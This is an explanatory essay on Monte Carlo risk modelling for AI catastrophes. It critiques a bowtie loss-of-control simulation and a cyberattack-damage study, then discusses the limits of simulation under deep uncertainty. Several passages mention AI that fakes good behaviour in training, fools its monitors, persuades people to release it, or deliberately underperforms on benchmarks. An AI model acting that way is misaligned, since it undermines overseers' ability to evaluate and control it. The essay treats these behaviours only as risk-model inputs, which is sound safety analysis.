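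The three barriers are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that still work on more capable systems. Adding the results for all six threats gives the chance of losing control. The simulation used triangular distributions for the inputs and 1,000 runs, enough to estimate a median and a 90% range. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

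The central figure doesn't require a simulation, because multiplying and adding the averages of the input distributions gives 12.9%. The simulation mainly adds the range, which is very narrow for a prediction about AI in 2070.

The reported range is narrow because the simulation drew 23 inputs independently, so high draws for some offset low draws for others. Setting every input to the bottom of its distribution gives a 4.3% chance of losing control, and setting every input to the top gives 30%. If all the inputs rose and fell together, the 90% range would be about 6% to 23%. In the study's sensitivity test, changing only the six starting probabilities, all in the same direction, moved the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the reported range.

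Some of the model's inputs should rise and fall together because they describe the same thing. The same alignment techniques guard against three of the threats, but the model treats these techniques as three separate barriers and draws a value for each independently. In the same run, the techniques could work well against deceptive AI and badly against self-improving AI.

The model also assumes that barriers fail independently, but an AI that can fake good behavior in training might also fool the people monitoring it. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their separate probabilities allow, the most likely inputs would give a 38% chance of losing control instead of 12%. The paper lists correlated failures as a limitation, but its reported range doesn't account for them.

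The inputs came from surveys, reports and forum posts. According to the notes, the ranges were often inferred because no source gave them. For example, the 60% chance that containment fails is based partly on informal role-playing games in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. The triangular distributions around such guesses are also narrow, with most allowing a barrier's chance of failure to vary by only 10 percentage points in either direction.

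#### The severity score

The right side of the bowtie shows six consequences, such as economic breakdown and human extinction or disempowerment, rated 7 to 10 for severity on a 10-point scale. The model's expected severity is 1.85, with a 90% range of 1.75 to 1.96. The researchers present this as the severity *if* humans lose control, and conclude that mitigation works in most scenarios.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion because it multiplies each severity by the chance of losing control. The low score therefore mostly reflects the 87% chance that humans stay in control. With the most likely inputs, the formula gives about 1.8, close to the published score. Without multiplying by the chance of losing control, the same inputs give about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together.

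The inputs imply a much worse outlook for the most extreme consequence than an average severity score shows. If humans lose control, the probability that all three barriers against extinction or disempowerment fail is 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 23%. Multiplying this by the probability of losing control gives about a 3% chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2070.

#### Was it the first?

The researchers believe theirs is the first public, fully quantified assessment of loss of control to combine a bowtie, fault and event trees, and Monte Carlo simulation. That may be true because the combination is so specific, but theirs is not the first quantified simulation of the subject. During a 2024 course, Gomez built a model that weighs an AI's dangerous capabilities against protective measures and produces a range of likelihoods (*A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of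 control*). Bates had simulated a closely related event two years earlier. Touzet and colleagues also discussed adapting bowties and Monte Carlo simulation to AI six months before the preprint appeared.

### Damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method from its companion paper to nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per successful attack to get the expected damage per year in dollars.

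The first step for each kind of attack was to estimate a baseline, the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no significant help. The baseline figures came from crime statistics, case studies and industry reports, and a specialist reviewed each model. Good data are scarce because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

They then estimated how much AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators of what an AI system can do. One contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and the other 40 real software flaws. Experts looked at five tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated each factor on the assumption that this was the hardest task the attackers' AI could solve. The results compare the baseline with two levels of AI:

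- the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks on the first benchmark and 12.5% on the second
- a hypothetical system that can solve even the hardest tasks on both

Nine of the 43 human experts invited estimated the factors for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. That model has ten factors, so each expert had to estimate 50 combinations of factor and task. For each combination, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Because this takes so long, Murray and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds and estimate the factors for all nine models. A human specialist checked Claude's estimates for implausible values.

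The analysts fitted Beta distributions to the probabilities and PERT distributions to the quantities. Each run used a single expert's distributions for every factor, unlike Bates's simulation, which mixed different people's answers.

#### What the models found

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine models, and it was higher still with the hypothetical system. The 2025 systems raised expected damage most in the model of email fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at writing personalised messages and researching victims. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is the most important skill in that model.

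Expected damage fell in two models, those of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation in the simulated experts' responses was that current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attributed the fall partly to the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

An invented example shows how this can lower the mean. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack has a most likely value of $10 million and a range of 5 to 100 million. With AI, the most likely value rises to 12 million, but the range is only 8 to 20 million. The PERT means are:

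$$\frac{5 + 4 \times 10 + 100}{6} \approx 24.2, \qquad \frac{8 + 4 \times 12 + 20}{6} \approx 12.7$$

The best guess has gone up by a fifth, but the expected damage has nearly halved. A change in how an expert describes uncertainty can therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI.

For the ransomware model, human experts and experts simulated by a language model gave similar probabilities, which differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving three quantities reduces the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were more than ten times as high as the language model's.

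The human experts' results were also much more skewed, with at least three quarters of runs producing less damage than the mean. Bates's results had the same pattern, but Murray and colleagues used the mean as their main figure and showed the spread next to it.

Both the simulated and the human experts gave some odd estimates. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though their instructions specified that it could also solve the easier ones. One human expert gave an estimate a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

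#### What contributes to the increase and the uncertainty

Murray and colleagues calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in damage, using logarithms because the factors multiply. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and makes success four times as likely, total damage rises eightfold. On this logarithmic scale, the number of attackers accounts for one third of the increase and the likelihood of success for two thirds. The largest contributor varied across the nine models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

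They also measured how much the distribution of total damage would change if one factor were known exactly. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty. In nearly every model, the distribution became wider as AI became more capable. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the task got harder.

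The models leave out some links between factors. For example, more criminals will probably try an attack that is more likely to work, but the models don't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success. Suppose there are either 10 or 30 attackers, with one attempt each, and the success rate is either 1% or 3%, with both values of each factor equally likely. If the number of attackers and the success rate are independent, the average is 0.4 successful attacks. If the higher numbers always occur together, it is 0.5.

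A larger omission is the possibility that benchmark scores understate an AI system's abilities, either because testers don't try hard enough to bring them out or because the system deliberately performs badly. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other source of uncertainty, because low scores would make all the models underestimate the risk at once.

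Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their figures for "current" AI are also a year old. The most useful findings are probably the comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most, and the points on which experts disagree.

### Chains of events and combinations of conditions

The three simulations combine their steps differently, which helps explain why one produces a highly skewed distribution and another a narrow, symmetrical one.

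| Simulation | How the steps combine | Source of the inputs | What affects the spread most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates | One product of six steps | 42 survey responses | Low answers to single steps, especially on whether an AGI could overpower humanity |
| Bowtie preprint | Sum of six products | Ranges inferred from publications | Starting probabilities of the threats, with independent draws keeping the range narrow |
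| Murray and colleagues | Nine separate products | Human and simulated experts | All four factors about equally, and differences between experts |

In Bates's chain, one low answer makes the whole risk low, but a single chain leaves out other routes to disaster. The bowtie has six routes, and a strong barrier blocks only one of them. Because it adds up the routes as if they were separate, it leaves out causes that could open several of them together.

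None of the three simulations samples combinations of world conditions, such as an arms race with weak governance and a fast takeoff. Bates follows a single chain, and the bowtie has six chains that lead to the same event. Murray and colleagues choose their nine kinds of attack by hand before the simulation starts.

The network contains one world condition, the ability of the attackers' AI, which affects many factors at once. This condition is fixed at one level at a time, although the network could also use a probability for each level. International governance appears in the bowtie only as a barrier that works or fails, with no effect on the other barriers.

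An analyst could add world conditions to a chain by letting each condition change the probabilities of several steps at once. Suppose an arms race occurs in a third of futures and raises the failure chance of every preventive barrier in the bowtie by 10 percentage points. In the other futures, each chance is 5 points lower, so the averages stay the same. With the most likely inputs, the chance of losing control is then 21% with an arms race and 9% without one. The overall chance is 13%, almost the same as the published result, but the analyst can now see which futures are more dangerous.

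## What simulation cannot settle when its inputs are highly uncertain

The published simulations ran thousands of times on inputs that were partly guesses. More runs would have made their results more repeatable, but no more accurate if the guesses were wrong.

### Sampling error and input error

A simulation's result can be wrong because it used too few random draws (sampling error) or because the analyst entered the wrong probabilities (input error). Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10%, but an analyst's inputs imply 5%. Typical results look like this:

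| Runs | Disasters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 4.96% to 5.04% |

With 100 runs, the interval is wide enough to include the true value. With a million, it is very narrow and excludes it. If *p* is the probability that the inputs imply, *N* the number of runs and *b* the gap between *p* and the truth, the typical error is:

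$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + b^2}$$

This comes to 5.5 percentage points with 100 runs and 5.0 with 10,000, and further runs make almost no difference.

The analyst doesn't know *b*, but she can estimate it roughly by running the simulation with different experts' inputs and comparing the results. Once the sampling error is about a third of the likely input error, eliminating it would reduce the total error by only 5%, so her time is better spent improving the inputs.

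### The tail can come from the choice of curve

Suppose experts put the median loss at 1 unit and the 95th percentile at 10. A lognormal distribution with σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40 fits both answers. So does a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a loss falls in proportion to a power of that loss:

$$P(L > x) = \frac{0.5}{x} \quad \text{for } x \ge 0.5$$

The two curves agree with everything the experts said, but they disagree about what lies beyond it:

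| | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 10 |
| 99th percentile | 26 | 50 |
| 99.9th percentile | 76 | 500 |
| Chance of a loss above 1,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Mean | 2.7 | Infinite |

With the Pareto curve, the average loss is typically about 5.5 over 10,000 runs and 7.8 over a million, and it keeps rising with more runs. Real losses have some upper limit, so the analyst can cap them in the simulation. The mean is 4.3 if she counts every loss above 1,000 as 1,000, and 7.8 if she sets the limit at a million, so the expected loss depends on a limit that she probably chose without much thought.

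Even good data might not settle which curve is right. Among 100 recorded losses, the chance that none exceeds 50 is 77% under the lognormal curve and 37% under the Pareto curve, so a record without a loss that large is only weak evidence for the lognormal curve's thinner tail.

It may help to ask experts how much rarer a loss becomes when it is ten times as large. Under the Pareto curve, the answer is always ten times. Under the lognormal curve, a loss above 100 is 100 times as rare as one above 10, and a loss above 1,000 is over 1,000 times as rare as one above 100. An expert may have reasons to prefer one pattern, such as a view on whether a failure in one company can spread to others. If not, the analyst should run the simulation with both curves and report both results.

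### When a single distribution hides ignorance

In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (1996), the risk analyst Scott Ferson argued that the method is appropriate for variation but not for partial ignorance. An analyst who knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 10 has no distribution to draw from. She will often choose a uniform distribution, but she is then assuming that all values are equally likely, which is much more than she knows.

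The extra claim has large effects when several such quantities are combined. Suppose five of them add up to a total that could be anywhere from 0 to 50. With independent uniform draws, 90% of runs give a total between about 14 and 36, and only 1 run in 3,840 exceeds 45. The analyst had no evidence that a total above 45 was unlikely. The low frequency of such totals comes entirely from assuming uniform distributions and independence. Ferson concluded that a Monte Carlo simulation can't be used to show that a risk is *no greater* than a given level.

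#### Two-level simulation

One response to uncertain inputs is to simulate ignorance and chance in separate loops. Suppose attackers will make ten attempts on a country's power companies next year, all with the same success rate, which experts say only is between 2% and 20%. Three or more successes would overwhelm repair crews.

The outer loop draws a success rate, and the inner loop simulates the ten attempts 10,000 times at that rate. Repeating this for 200 different rates gives 200 probabilities of three or more successes. An ordinary simulation with a uniform distribution would merge them into a single figure, 11%. The two-level simulation shows that they range from about 0.1% to 32%, with about a quarter above 20%. The radioactive waste assessment described earlier, with its 300 exceedance curves, used the same approach.

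#### Probability boxes

The "quarter" in that result still assumes that all success rates from 2% to 20% are equally likely. A probability box, or p-box, drops this assumption. It gives the lowest and highest exceedance probabilities that are consistent with what the analyst claims to know. In this example, they come from calculating the results at 2% and at 20%:

| Successful attacks | Uniform distribution | Lowest | Highest |
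|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 64% | 18% | 89% |
| 2 or more | 31% | 1.6% | 62% |
| 3 or more | 11% | 0.09% | 32% |
| 4 or more | 3% | 0.003% | 12% |

If the experts' range is right and the attempts are independent at any given rate, the chance of three or more successes is at most 32%. Ferson wanted this kind of upper limit. An analyst can also make no assumption about how the inputs depend on each other, but the probability box then often becomes too wide to be useful. The experts may also be wrong that the rate can't exceed 20%.

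#### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, object that a decision needs a single probability. Suppose a defence costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 that would follow three or more successful attacks. It is worth buying if the probability of that many successful attacks is above 10%. The box runs from 0.09% to 32%, so it doesn't show whether the defence is worth buying. But a government has to either buy it or not, and either way it acts as if the probability were on one particular side of 10%.

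Judging every option by its worst case can also lead to bad choices. Suppose one ticket costs 20 and pays 100 if three or more attacks succeed, and another costs 75 and pays 100 if fewer than three do. In their respective worst cases, the first ticket has an expected payout of 0.09 and the second 68. A cautious buyer who judges them separately therefore refuses both, even though buying both would cost 95 and be certain to pay 100.

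The Bayesians are right about decisions, but this doesn't make the single probability better founded. The uniform distribution gives 11%, so the government should buy the defence. Another analyst might represent the same ignorance with a log-uniform distribution, which makes the rate as likely to lie between 2% and 6.3% as between 6.3% and 20%. This gives 6%, so the government shouldn't buy it. Nothing the experts said favours either distribution. The analyst should therefore publish the box alongside the single probability, so officials can see that the decision depends on her choice of distribution.

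### Conditions nobody listed

Two-level simulations and p-boxes represent uncertainty about the listed inputs, but neither covers conditions missing from the list. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk. They consider such estimates useful for finding the main routes to harm and comparing ways to reduce it, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

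The total is a lower bound only if the listed routes aren't overestimated, and omissions can make it too high as well as too low. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models represent one attack against a fixed set of defences. Real defenders adapt, and attackers change tactics in response. A model could overstate the damage by leaving out the defenders' response, or understate it by leaving out the attackers' change of tactics.

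A systematic search can reduce the number of possible harms that a simulation omits. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessors imagine it at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from an AI that does something too well, such as planning an attack, and from one that fails at a task people rely on it for. The method favours breadth over detail, and its designers accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm.

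An analyst could estimate how many routes to disaster are still missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams independently list routes. The first lists 20, the second lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 30 routes. The teams have found 25 of them, leaving about five. For AI risk, this estimate is probably too low, because teams that have read the same books and papers tend to miss the same routes.

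The analyst can also add an "other" category for unlisted routes. If the listed routes give a 5% risk, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of an unlisted route that would carry a 10% risk, the total rises to about 7%. This at least makes the omission visible. But she can't base the 20% on evidence about a route nobody has described, and the category doesn't tell anyone what to prevent.

### Checking a model without outcomes

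Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues describe a dilemma for AI risk models, which can't be shown to be accurate unless someone tests them against the outcomes they are meant to help prevent.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. If one model gives a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%, reaching 2030 without one favours the first model by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that they influence investment and regulation, so an alarming estimate might lead governments to prevent the disaster it describes. The estimate would then look wrong even if it had been right.

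Forecasts of near-term AI progress are easier to check. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and on some benchmarks the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. A simulation that used the early forecasts would have treated those scores as rare outcomes. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

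#### Sensitivity analysis

Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks. The most familiar is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the inputs and sees how much the result changes. If a large change in an input makes little difference, an error in that input matters less. If the conclusion changes within the plausible range of an input, readers shouldn't rely on a single figure.

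Changing one input at a time can be misleading. Suppose a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail, and the analyst gives each a 1% chance of failing. Raising one of those chances to 50% increases the risk of disaster from 0.01% to only 0.5%, but raising both increases it to 25%. An analyst who tested the safeguards separately might conclude that neither matters much.

Shapley values account for such combinations. The analyst introduces the changes in every possible order, records how much each one adds, and takes the average. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each attack four times as likely to succeed, so that damage rises from $10 million to $80 million:

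| Order | Added by more attackers | Added by higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers first | $10 million | $60 million |
| Success rate first | $40 million | $30 million |
| Average (Shapley value) | $25 million | $45 million |

Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether the order of importance stays the same when different expert panels supply the inputs. If the success rate ranks first with every panel, the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong, for example if every panel overlooked the same defence.

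#### Testing parts of a model

Researchers can also test one part of a model with an uplift study, an experiment that compares the performance of people given access to an AI system with that of people without it. Suppose a model assumes that AI raises novices' success at one step of a cyberattack from 10% to 30%. A trial with 50 people in each group could measure that 20-point difference to within about 15 points either way. This would be enough to show that AI has some effect, but not whether the effect is small or very large.

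Such a trial tests only one step, so it doesn't show how many people would attempt the attack, how defenders would respond or whether attackers would choose another route. Jackson and colleagues also warn that as AI becomes part of attackers' ordinary tools, it will become harder to measure what they can do without it, so the baseline for such comparisons may disappear.

One recommendation is to record the assumptions behind every input, along with the evidence for them. The release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack should prompt a review. This makes it easier to notice when an assumption is no longer true, but it doesn't show that the original model was right.

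#### Comparing several models

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions give similar results, and that differences between the results show which assumptions matter most. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same safety measure as more effective than another.

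They point to Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. For AI catastrophes, there are no past results to base the weights on, so they would be another set of judgements. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if the models use the same experts or copy one another's assumptions. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that AGI forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

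### Choosing a policy without trusting the probabilities

All these checks may still leave people far apart. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts don't know or can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. They start from a proposed policy and use simulation to look for futures in which it fails:

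1. List the policies, the uncertain conditions and what would count as failure.
2. Run every policy through thousands of futures spread across the possible conditions, without claiming that these futures are equally likely.
3. Use scenario discovery to describe the futures in which a policy fails.
4. Change the policy to fix its weaknesses, then run it again.
5. Compare the remaining options and ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice.

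A small invented example shows how the last step works. The numbers are total losses, including the cost of the policy:

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress | Fast progress and arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Monitor AI and prepare to act | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Strict limits now | 30 | 30 | 35 |

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Monitoring's largest regret is 60 − 35 = 25, which occurs with an arms race. The largest regret is 65 for doing nothing and 30 for strict limits. Monitoring therefore looks like the safest compromise, and this comparison doesn't require estimating any probabilities.

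Strict limits would have a lower *expected* loss than monitoring only if the probability of the arms-race future were above a break-even point, which is 50% if all the other futures have slow progress and 37.5% if they all have fast progress. Experts who put that probability at 5%, 15% and 30% disagree by a factor of six, but they should all prefer monitoring to strict limits.

The approach still requires judgements about likelihood. Suppose analysts add a fourth future in which AI causes a loss of 1,000 unless strict limits are already in place, in which case the loss is 35. Strict limits would then have the smallest maximum regret, however improbable that future is. Analysts must therefore decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and this decision can affect the answer as much as an explicit probability would.

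#### The 2026 RAND report

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AGI, though their report reviews published forecasts and doesn't run new simulations. They urge officials to prepare for serious scenarios without first agreeing on how likely those scenarios are. They also separate policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as building the government's ability to test AI systems, from policies whose value depends on when it arrives. For example, aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense if it is not.

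One objection to planning for rare extreme scenarios is that a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. Money spent on preparing for AGI isn't available for other problems, and early regulation may hold back useful research in ways that are hard to measure. Policies that are useful across many futures reduce this problem, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on them.

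Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete signs that should make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. They also warn against automatic tripwires, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. These positions are compatible if a sign leads to a review rather than a fixed response, but a review is easier to ignore. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time if AGI arrives very soon.

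Language models drafted most of the RAND report. Researchers who checked the drafts found that they sometimes cited papers that didn't exist or overstated the certainty of a source's claims. Each of the four authors then checked every reference. This should catch false citations, but is less likely to catch relevant arguments that the models left out. The report is best read as a checked summary of the debate, and its agreement with other sources is not independent evidence.

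### Risk levels in bands

When inputs are poor, analysts can also use broad ranges of probability instead of exact figures. Wisakanto and colleagues use nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They combine these with six severity levels. The lowest starts at one death, the fifth at 3.5 million and the sixth at 500 million. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. They argue that broad bands avoid the false precision of an exact figure for an unprecedented event.

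The probability bands can't be treated as precise either. If a scenario has three steps and each has a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole scenario is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range covers three bands, so assessors who pick one band for the scenario claim more precision than their judgements about the steps support. The band edges also separate nearly equal probabilities, such as 1 in 99 and 1 in 101, while probabilities as different as 1 in 11 and 1 in 99 share a band.

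Wisakanto and colleagues give everyday examples to help assessors choose a likelihood level, but they put several at the wrong level. They list the chance of throwing a double six three times in a row as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, when it is actually 1 in 46,656. They also rank a straight flush as more likely than four of a kind, which is in fact much more common. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they show how hard it is to judge small probabilities, even in games with known odds.

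When several scenarios involve the same group of system features, the method reports their highest risk level instead of the average, so that harmless scenarios can't lower the reported risk. This suits a search for severe cases, but a group with one scenario at level 6 gets the same result as a group with twenty, although twenty separate routes to harm would usually be more dangerous.

Team assessments also use the highest estimate that remains after the assessors compare their reasons. Suppose each assessor is equally likely to be one level too low, right or one level too high, independently of the others. A single assessor is too high a third of the time, but the highest of five estimates is too high 87% of the time. Discussion may remove some of these errors, but the result is still better suited to deciding what to investigate first than to calculating an expected loss.

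### Which uses survive poor inputs

Poor inputs matter more for some questions than for others. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can be good enough for choosing between safety measures but not for enforcing a limit on risk.

| Use of the simulation | Can it survive poor inputs? |
|---|---|
| Finding which inputs matter most | Often, if the order stays the same with other experts, curves and scoring rules |
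| Ranking measures against the same route to harm | Often, because shared errors cancel out |
| Ranking measures against different routes | Only if the relative size of the routes is reasonably clear |
| Finding conditions in which a policy fails | Yes, among the listed conditions, if the rule for calculating harm is sound |
| Showing that risk is below a threshold | Only if the whole plausible range is below it and no important route is missing |
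| Giving a headline probability | No, except as a summary of stated assumptions |

Errors that affect every option equally don't change which option is best. Suppose an analyst doesn't know whether there will be 10 or 1,000 attacks. One measure halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and another reduces the damage from each success by 30%. If both cost the same, the first is better whatever the number of attacks, even though the expected total damage is 100 times higher with 1,000 attacks than with 10.

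A simulation with highly uncertain inputs may not settle whether a risk is below a threshold. Suppose a regulator will allow a system only if its yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1%. A simulation puts the risk at 0.5%, and the analyst is 90% sure that this is right to within a factor of ten. If her uncertainty is lognormal, there is a 31% chance that the true risk is above the limit. To be 95% sure of meeting the limit, she would need an estimate of at most 0.1%. Leaving out routes to catastrophe makes a finding that the risk is below the limit even less reliable. It doesn't weaken a finding that the risk is above the limit, because if the listed routes alone exceed it, and their probabilities aren't overestimated, adding more routes can't bring the total below it.

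Rankings of safety measures become unreliable when an uncertain assumption affects some measures more than others. One measure might halve the risk of cyberattacks and another might halve the risk of losing control of an AI, so their order depends on which risk is larger. Criminals might also respond to the top-ranked measure by switching to a route the model leaves out, which could make that measure nearly useless.

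The choice of tail can also reverse the ranking of two measures. Suppose the loss with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10 cannot exceed a million. Measure A reduces every loss by 30%, while measure B only caps losses at 50. With the lognormal curve, A reduces the average loss by 0.80 and B by 0.09. With the Pareto curve, A reduces it by 2.3 and B by 5.0. An analyst who tried only the lognormal curve would confidently recommend A, and a million more runs would increase her confidence without testing the choice of curve.
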